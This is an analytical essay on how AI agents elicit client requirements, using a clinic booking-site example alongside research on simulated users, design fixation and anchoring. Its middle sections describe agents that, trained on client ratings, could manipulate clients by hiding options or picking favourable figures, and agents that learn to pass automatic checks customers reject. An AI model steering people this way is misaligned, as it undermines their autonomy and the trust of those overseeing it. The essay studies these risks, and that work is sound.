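Suppose the clinic's agent assigns a 50% chance that the manager insists on keeping health details out of reminders. She then deletes the words "diabetes clinic" from a draft. The agent estimates a 90% chance that she would do this if she does insist, and a 30% chance if she doesn't, perhaps to shorten the message. The probability that she insists rises to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.15) = 75%.

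An agent that solved this game would ask a question whenever the expected benefit outweighed the burden of asking, without needing a special reward for it. It would also have a reason to check with the manager before texting 300 patients, because a 25% chance of being wrong matters more when she can't undo the result. CollabLLM and SWEET-RL train agents in roughly this situation, with a hidden goal or solution in place of *θ*, although the agents don't calculate their beliefs explicitly.

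The standard game assumes that the person has a fixed *θ*, knows it and acts on it in a way the machine can model. A common model is

*P(h | s, θ) ∝ exp(β Q(h, s, θ))*

where *Q* is how good an action is for someone who wants *θ*, and *β* is how reliably the person picks good actions. This suits unspoken requirements. It can also suit tacit ones if the machine learns from what people do, but not if it trusts the receptionist's false account of how she fills the diary. The manager's *θ* doesn't yet include a view on waiting lists, so there is nothing there for the machine to infer. And when the doctors and the receptionist disagree, somebody has to decide whose *θ* counts.

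Later researchers have relaxed some of these assumptions. In *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019), Lawrence Chan and colleagues studied a person who learns what they like by trying things while a machine helps, but the person's underlying preferences are still fixed from the start.

### What simulated users leave out

Training requires thousands of conversations, so researchers use simulated users, which usually build in stronger forms of the same assumptions. In *ClarEval* (2026), a test of programming agents, the simulated user is a lookup table. If the agent asks about order, it returns "Sort it descending." CollabLLM's simulated writers are more natural because they make spelling mistakes and start with vague requests, but they can read a finished document that represents what they want. SWEET-RL's simulated users answer from the reference solution.

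*ACCORD* compares six earlier tests of how agents work with users, including SWEET-RL's. All six include existing preferences that the user hasn't mentioned, but they cover little else. One partly covers flexible preferences, another partly covers preferences that can't be met, and none covers preferences that form when the user learns something.

In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026), the simulated user says it has no preference when its description doesn't cover the question, which happened in about one answer in six. A real client might say the same and then form a preference after seeing a draft, but this simulated user can't. An agent could therefore learn to drop the subject when it should show an example. Training with simulated users like COPREF's, who sometimes need an example or explanation, might avoid this.

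### Simulated and real users compared

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared how 451 people and 31 language models played the same customers in 165 airline and shopping tasks. The models were more cooperative than the people, gave more information at the start and objected less when something went wrong. About 29% of people's messages were short, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's. On a 100-point index of similarity to people, the best model scored 76.0, while groups of people compared with one another scored 92.7.

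The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% of the time with simulated customers. An agent trained on these simulated customers would get little practice at coaxing out missing details or dealing with an annoyed customer. Prompting one simulator to behave more like the people in the study made some of its behavior more realistic, but its overall score fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

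The automatic check of success, which tests whether the agent left the right entries in a database, also often didn't match people's judgments. People considered 71% of the conversations that failed the check successful, and a third of those that passed unsuccessful or only partly successful. They may have missed some errors in records they couldn't see. Still, an agent trained to pass this check would often learn to produce results that customers didn't consider successful.

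Real users also differ from one another. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) tested shopping tasks with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. On tasks where the agent succeeded 60% of the time with simulated users, it succeeded only 39% of the time with Americans. On tasks where it failed all five times with simulated users, it succeeded 31% of the time with Americans. Part of the second gap is expected, because the researchers grouped tasks by their results with simulated users, and an agent can fail five times through bad luck. Agents succeeded less often with speakers of African American English (39%) than with speakers of standard American English (51%), and simulated users also predicted results less accurately for African American English speakers. An agent that learns only from simulated users may therefore serve some clients worse than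 others without its developers noticing.

Real users are sometimes easier for agents to work with than simulated ones. Qian and colleagues' agents did better in two of UserRL's games when real people played the user instead of GPT-4o. In the guessing game, the larger agent scored 0.56 with GPT-4o and 0.78 with people. GPT-4o tended to answer "yes", "no" or "maybe", while people offered hints. However, a game encourages people to help, and they know the answer they are hinting at.

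The most common mistake agents could learn from this training is asking too many questions. Simulated users don't get bored, and training with one that can answer anything rewards an agent for asking about everything. In Saracay and colleagues' test with such users, GPT-5.2 asked a median of nine questions. Subtracting the user's effort from the reward should help, but CollabLLM and PPP both did this and still produced agents that asked some needless questions. PPP's agent also asked real users more high-effort questions than the untrained model did, which Sun and colleagues attribute partly to the simulator's inaccurate estimates of how much effort a question takes.

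The choice of simulated user can determine whether training helps. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained copies of one small assistant, changing only the simulated user. One simulator was a language model told to play a user. Another was the same model after training on messages that real people had sent to chatbots. In a study with 283 people, the assistant trained with the role-playing model beat the untrained assistant 51% of the time, no better than chance. The assistant trained with the more realistic simulator beat it 58% of the time.

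In automatic tests, using a larger model to simulate the user helped when the model was trained on real messages, but not when it was only role-playing. The more realistic simulator, trained on real messages, had its greatest advantage in creative writing and none in mathematics and programming, where most tasks have a correct answer. This suggests that realism matters most when the user's wishes determine what counts as good work, as they do in most commissions.

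Researchers are now training user simulators to be more difficult. *MIMESIS* (2026) covers 13 kinds of behaviour, including keeping criteria hidden, changing goals and not cooperating with clarifying questions. Training raised its score on one measure of realism from 73.9 to 80.2. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) reports that assistants trained with a more realistic simulator satisfied more items on checklists of users' needs.

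Getting the content of a simulated client's answers right is harder. Suh and colleagues' realistic simulator learned from people's chats with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024, and few of those people were commissioning work that others would have to accept. Even in Zhou, Sun and colleagues' study, the real people were playing customers whose goals the researchers had written. They could show how an impatient person withholds a travel date, but not how the clinic's manager would react when she first saw a waiting list.

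## When elicitation changes the preference

The clinic's manager insisted on a waiting list only after she saw a draft that had one. Before that, she would have accepted a page without it. Whoever chooses what a client sees therefore influences what the client wants, and an agent does this whenever it chooses a question, a draft or an explanation.

### How an agent can choose what the client wants

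The formula for the value of a clarifying question treats *θ*, what the user wants, as fixed. For an unformed requirement, *θ(s)* would be more accurate, where *s* is the series of questions, drafts and explanations the user goes through. The agent is discovering a preference if *θ(s)* is the same for every reasonable *s*, and is partly choosing one if it isn't.

This matters most when an agent learns from how satisfied the client is at the end. It then looks for the *s* and the action *a* that give the highest value of

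*U(θ(s), a)*

An agent trained on client ratings can raise them by doing better work, or by leading the client to want something easier to build. Suppose the agent builds plain booking pages well and waiting lists clumsily. A manager who has never seen a waiting list rates the plain page 9 out of 10. A manager who has seen one rates the clumsy waiting list 7 and the plain page 5. Training on these ratings would teach the agent not to show waiting lists, even though nobody intended to hide them.

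### Informing, steering and manipulating

One way to tell informing, steering and manipulating apart is to look at what changes the client's mind. An agent informs her if she changes it because of a relevant fact or a new option. It steers her if the order, emphasis or selection of what it presents pushes her towards an answer without giving her a reason for it. Manipulation is steering that she would object to if she knew how it worked and whose purpose it served. On these definitions, an agent can manipulate someone without intending to.

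Informing is hard to distinguish from steering when an explanation is true but incomplete. The agent told the manager that nightly diary checks could lead to double bookings. Suppose it didn't mention that constant checks would prevent patients from booking whenever the diary program is down. Every explanation leaves something out, so an omission alone can't count as steering. The agent arguably steered her if the missing fact would have changed her answer.

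Steering is harder to tell from manipulation when the agent, to win approval for a waiting list, first shows the user an unusually bleak screen that says "No appointments", then a friendlier one with the list. Asking whether she would mind the trick is a better test than asking whether it would still work if the agent disclosed it, because people can be influenced by things they know about. She might not mind, since the list is useful and easy to remove. She would probably feel differently if the agent's developer charged extra for waiting lists.

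An agent can also manipulate someone with a true statement. "Most clinics hold back no appointments for phone callers" could be accurate but misleading if most of those clinics have young patients. If the agent had no better comparison, it was informing the manager, though badly. But if it had figures for clinics like hers, and training had taught it to choose whichever figures favoured the simpler design, it was manipulating her. She would read the same sentence in both cases, so a record of the conversation can't always show whether she was manipulated.

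### Designers who copied a flawed example

In 1991 David Jansson and Steven Smith of Texas A&M University tested how examples affect designers. They asked participants to design things such as a bicycle rack for a car, a measuring cup for blind people and a spill-proof coffee cup. Some participants also saw a picture of an existing solution with deliberate flaws. The pictured coffee cup, for example, had a straw and mouthpiece, although the brief, reproduced in *Disposable Spill-Proof Coffee Cup*, ruled them out.

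People who saw an example produced about as many designs as people who didn't, but their designs resembled the example more. Song recounts in *Fixation by Design* that the example's flaws kept reappearing even though the researchers had pointed them out. Jansson and Smith called this design fixation.

Later researchers have questioned how to interpret such results. *Exposure effects in design idea generation* asks whether people conform to an example or simply produce ideas that were likely to occur to them anyway. Comparing them with a group that sees no example helps to answer this. Many later experiments also found that people produced fewer ideas after seeing an example. Vasconcelos, Neroni and colleagues (2017), in *Idea representation and elaboration in design inspiration and fixation experiments*, reanalysed three experiments and found another possible reason. In two of them, people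 without an example wrote more ideas as text alone, while those with one worked their ideas out in more detail, which takes longer. This could explain why they produced fewer ideas, but not why people copy an example's flaws.

Examples can also help. Sio, Kotovsky and Cagan (2015), in *Fixation or inspiration?*, combined 43 design studies and found that people who saw examples explored fewer categories of ideas, but their ideas were more novel. Designs that copied more from the examples also tended to be better. For elicitation, though, the narrower range is a loss, because a client can't react to an option that nobody draws.

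### Fixation and AI-generated images

In *The Effects of Generative AI on Design Fixation and Divergent Thinking*, Wadinambiarachchi, Kelly and colleagues (2024) tested whether an AI image generator would help designers avoid copying an example. Sixty people with some visual design experience saw an example character with 14 distinctive features, then had 20 minutes to sketch characters for a friendly chatbot. A third worked without help, a third could use Google Images, and a third could use the image generator Midjourney V4. Two raters who didn't know the aims of the experiment counted how many of the 14 features each sketch repeated.

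Converted to percentages, the results of the study's statistical model imply that a typical sketch repeated about 24% of the features when made without help, 33% with Google Images and 35% with Midjourney. Midjourney fairly clearly led to more repetition than no help, but its difference from Google Images is much smaller than the uncertainty in either estimate, so the experiment gives little reason to think AI images cause more repetition than ordinary ones. *Inkspire* (2025) nevertheless describes the Midjourney group as significantly more fixated than the image-search group.

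People who used Midjourney also produced slightly less original sketches. They seemed to produce fewer sketches, with less variety, but those differences could be due to chance. Some of them shifted their attention from the example to the AI's images, which Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues call "fixation displacement". Song, who teaches design at Harvard, describes something similar in class. A student arrives with an unresolved idea, generates an image, and forty minutes later is refining the image and has often forgotten the best part of the idea. This is one teacher's observation, but a client could easily do the same with an agent's first draft.

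Other studies have found benefits. In *Creativity in the Age of AI* (Fu, Bin and colleagues, 2024), 36 designers made social media advertisements for a real organisation, once with the image generator DALL-E 2 and once without AI. Five reviewers from the organisation, who didn't know which advertisements had been made with AI, rated the AI-supported ones as more creative and "weird", but no more useful or representative of the organisation. Designers who had never used such tools also came up with more ideas, and more kinds of idea, in a separate test afterwards. *Evaluating the impact of AIGC-Supported design ideation on Designers' cognitive load* (2026) concludes that AI images help most early on, when designers are looking for a range of ideas.

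None of these later studies repeats the chatbot experiment. Fu and colleagues didn't measure copying from an example, so their results don't contradict that experiment. All three studied designers producing ideas, not clients deciding what to accept, so the studies support the worry about clients only by analogy.

### First numbers and later valuations

Experiments on anchoring, in which a number people see first influences their later judgements, come closer to measuring preferences. In *Coherent Arbitrariness*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec showed 55 business students six products, including wine, chocolates and a cordless keyboard. The students first said whether they would buy each one for a dollar price equal to the last two digits of their social security number, then named the most they would pay. Any answer could lead to a real purchase, so the students had reason to answer carefully.

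The fifth of students with the highest numbers offered an average of $56 for the keyboard, and the fifth with the lowest offered $16. But more than 95% of the students valued the keyboard more than a cordless trackball. They seemed to know which product they preferred but not how much it was worth to them.

Ariely and colleagues suggest that people start with a range of acceptable prices. They refuse a price above the range, but within it an arbitrary influence can determine whether they accept. They then remember that decision and make later ones fit it. If the clinic's manager would accept anything from two to ten reserved appointments per doctor, the agent's first suggestion may determine which number she chooses, though she would still refuse twenty. So her limits may be requirements that the agent can discover, but the exact number is partly a result of how the agent asked.

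Trying something out doesn't necessarily remove the influence of a number suggested beforehand. In another experiment, 132 people heard an unpleasant sound. Some were asked whether they would listen again for 10 cents, others were asked about 50 cents, and the rest weren't asked. They then named a price for hearing it in each of nine further trials. Those who had considered 50 cents asked for about 60 cents on average, while those who had considered 10 asked for 40. The gap persisted as they became more familiar with the sound. Similarly, a manager who tries a prototype may still be influenced by the number it starts with.

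The size of the effect is disputed. According to the Nottingham School of Economics, Maniadis, Tufano and List revisited the Ariely study and found a more modest effect. Uri, Joe and Leif (2013), in *Forthcoming in the American Economic Review*, replied that the new results were entirely consistent with the original ones. Li, Maniadis and Sedikides, in *Anchoring in Economics*, later reviewed 53 studies of what people would pay or accept, and report that the first studies found strong effects and later ones found weaker, less consistent effects.

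*Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* combines 2,601 results on all kinds of judgement. The average effect is about 0.8 standard deviations, which is large, and it remains large after a correction for unpublished failures. The effect is weaker or absent when the number is random or people have a financial incentive. Social security digits are therefore a poor model for an agent's suggestions, which look relevant and which the client has some reason to trust. An agent's influence could be stronger. Some of that influence would be reasonable, because a suggestion from someone who has built many booking sites is evidence of what works.

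### Safeguards an agent can copy

Human designers have several ways to limit their influence on a client, though they often use them for other reasons.

| Practice | Can an agent copy it? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Show several options | Easily | The options may all be alike |
| Give reasons for and against | Easily | A fluent explanation can also persuade |
| Bring in an independent critic | Only partly | A second model may share the first one's habits |
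| Allow time to reconsider | Easily, if the deadline permits | The client may simply stick to her first answer |

An agent can draw five booking pages as easily as one, but *Understanding Design Fixation in Generative AI* (2025) proposes that generative models can themselves become fixated. Five pages that differ only in colour would give the manager little choice, so the agent should vary something that matters and tell her which possibilities it left out. It can also show rough versions first, such as the lower-resolution images that *Inkspire* explores.

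Reasons help because the manager can dispute them. If the agent says, "I put the waiting list first because patients often cancel," she can reply that hers rarely do. The agent should also give the best reason against its own recommendation.

Independent review is the hardest part of the human process for an AI agent to copy. A colleague who had no part in the design can ask why the clinic needs online booking at all. A second AI model given only the brief and the finished page is likely to work from the same assumptions, especially if the two models had the same training. The agent would do better to ask the receptionist to look at the page before telling her what the manager chose.

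An agent should be able to give people time to reconsider easily, since it can keep every version and rebuild quickly. Breaks and reminders to consider other options are known remedies for fixation. Warnings have had mixed results. Jansson and Smith's warning didn't prevent copying, but Howard, Maier and colleagues found in *Overcoming design fixation through education and creativity methods* (2013) that teams of students copied less after learning about fixation. An agent shouldn't assume that a warning about its first draft will be enough to prevent fixation.

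### Which preference should count

If the manager's preferences change during the job, the agent could aim for what she wanted at the start, what she wants at the end, or what she would endorse after reflection.

Keeping to her original preferences protects her from manipulation, because the agent gains nothing by changing her mind. But it also disregards what she learns along the way. She would be annoyed to get a page without a waiting list just because she hadn't originally asked for one.

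The receptionist's preference at the end has a practical advantage, since that is when she accepts or refuses the work, and she has to live with the result. But the agent has influenced this preference, and she may have lowered her expectations to match what it could do. If the site can't connect to the clinic's diary program, she might come to say that she never minded copying bookings by hand. Philosophers call this an adaptive preference. If the agent satisfied it, the agent would look successful, but she would spend an hour a day copying bookings.

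The agent can deal with both problems by aiming for what she would endorse on reflection. She would keep the waiting list after learning more about it, and she would probably still want the diary connection if it became possible. However, the agent can't observe this preference and has to predict it. She may also reach different conclusions depending on which argument she hears first. An agent confident in its prediction might override what she says, which could be worse than taking a mistaken request at face value.

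For a commission, it is most sensible to build what she wants at the end and use the other two preferences to check it. The agent should keep a record of what she said at the start, point out what has changed, and ask whether she agrees with the reasons for the change. If she does, she has the final say over matters that are hers to decide, but her agreement doesn't settle what the doctors or patients want.

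### The case against preferences as the target

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that none of these preferences should be the ultimate target. People construct their preferences from reasons and values, and those preferences change with context, time and other people's influence. When someone's preferences conflict, an AI system can't tell from the preferences alone which one it should satisfy.

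Some changes in preference are easy to handle. If the manager changes her mind because she learns that nightly checks cause double bookings, the agent can try to satisfy her better-informed preference. But suppose that after a year with the site she cares more about a full diary and less about knowing her patients. Her preferences may have changed without her becoming better informed or more rational. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that appealing to informed preferences can't settle such cases, and that optimising for her current preferences risks manipulating them.

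They propose that AI systems should instead follow standards suited to their role, which the people affected should negotiate. The standard for a general assistant would be how a good assistant behaves. A good assistant doesn't assume it knows what someone wants, and it helps with hard choices without pretending to know the best answer. It lets a person's values develop without manipulating them, and it respects other people's interests. It still has to learn what each user prefers, but it treats those preferences as information about how to help.

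One reply is that ordinary preferences are good enough for most jobs. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues partly agree. They think learning to satisfy preferences can be appropriate for limited tasks, such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people know how to trade one aim against another. Designing a poster is probably such a task. Designing a booking site is a less clear case, because the site affects patients who never speak to the agent.

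A defender of preferences can also object that standards depend on people's judgments of what a good assistant does, and that the wording of the question could influence those judgments just as it influences what people want from a website. This objection is serious, but standards have the advantage that people can debate a public rule, such as "state the best reason against your recommendation", before any agent applies it. The manager, by contrast, forms her view of the waiting list during a conversation the agent controls.

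Another worry is paternalism. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues let a person's values take priority over her immediate request, and an agent could misuse this to ignore her. Following what she says at least leaves her in charge. The ideal of a good assistant includes respect for her autonomy, but it doesn't determine exactly when the agent should object rather than do as she asks.

Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, is sympathetic to the critique but points out that negotiating standards takes time and organisation, so groups without these could have less influence over the result. Li also describes a proposal to record values with their justifications. An agent could do this on a small scale by writing "wants a waiting list, because patients phone every morning to ask about cancellations", which is easier to reconsider later than "wants a waiting list".

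### Tests for a shaped preference

The manager can see the two pages for the first time only once, so an agent can't test both orders on the same manager. But a developer whose agent serves many clinics can randomize the order across managers. Suppose 70% of managers choose the waiting list when they see it first, and 50% when they see it second. Then at least 20% of managers would choose differently depending on the order, though the developer can't tell which ones from these figures. The developer could test the effects of opening numbers and recommendations in the same way.

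It also helps to compare a client's choices when options are shown together and when they are shown separately. Ariely and colleagues describe an experiment that Hsee's team used to explain such differences. One political candidate would bring 1,000 jobs to the district, and the other would bring 5,000 but had a conviction for drink-driving. People who judged the candidates separately favoured the first, while those who compared them favoured the second. Comparison makes the number of jobs easier to judge, so neither method is neutral. If a client's choice differs between the two, the agent should ask what she noticed in one case but not the other.

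With a single client, the agent can present the best case for the option she rejected, add any relevant facts it had left out, and ask again a few days later. It can also tell her how it chose what to show and ask whether she would have preferred a different selection. If she changes her answer, she has not yet settled on the requirement.

A consistent answer is weaker evidence that someone already had a preference than it seems. The manager, like the students with their prices, may repeat that she wants four reserved appointments because she remembers saying so. To find out whether the number came from her, the agent has to ask how many she needs before it suggests a number.
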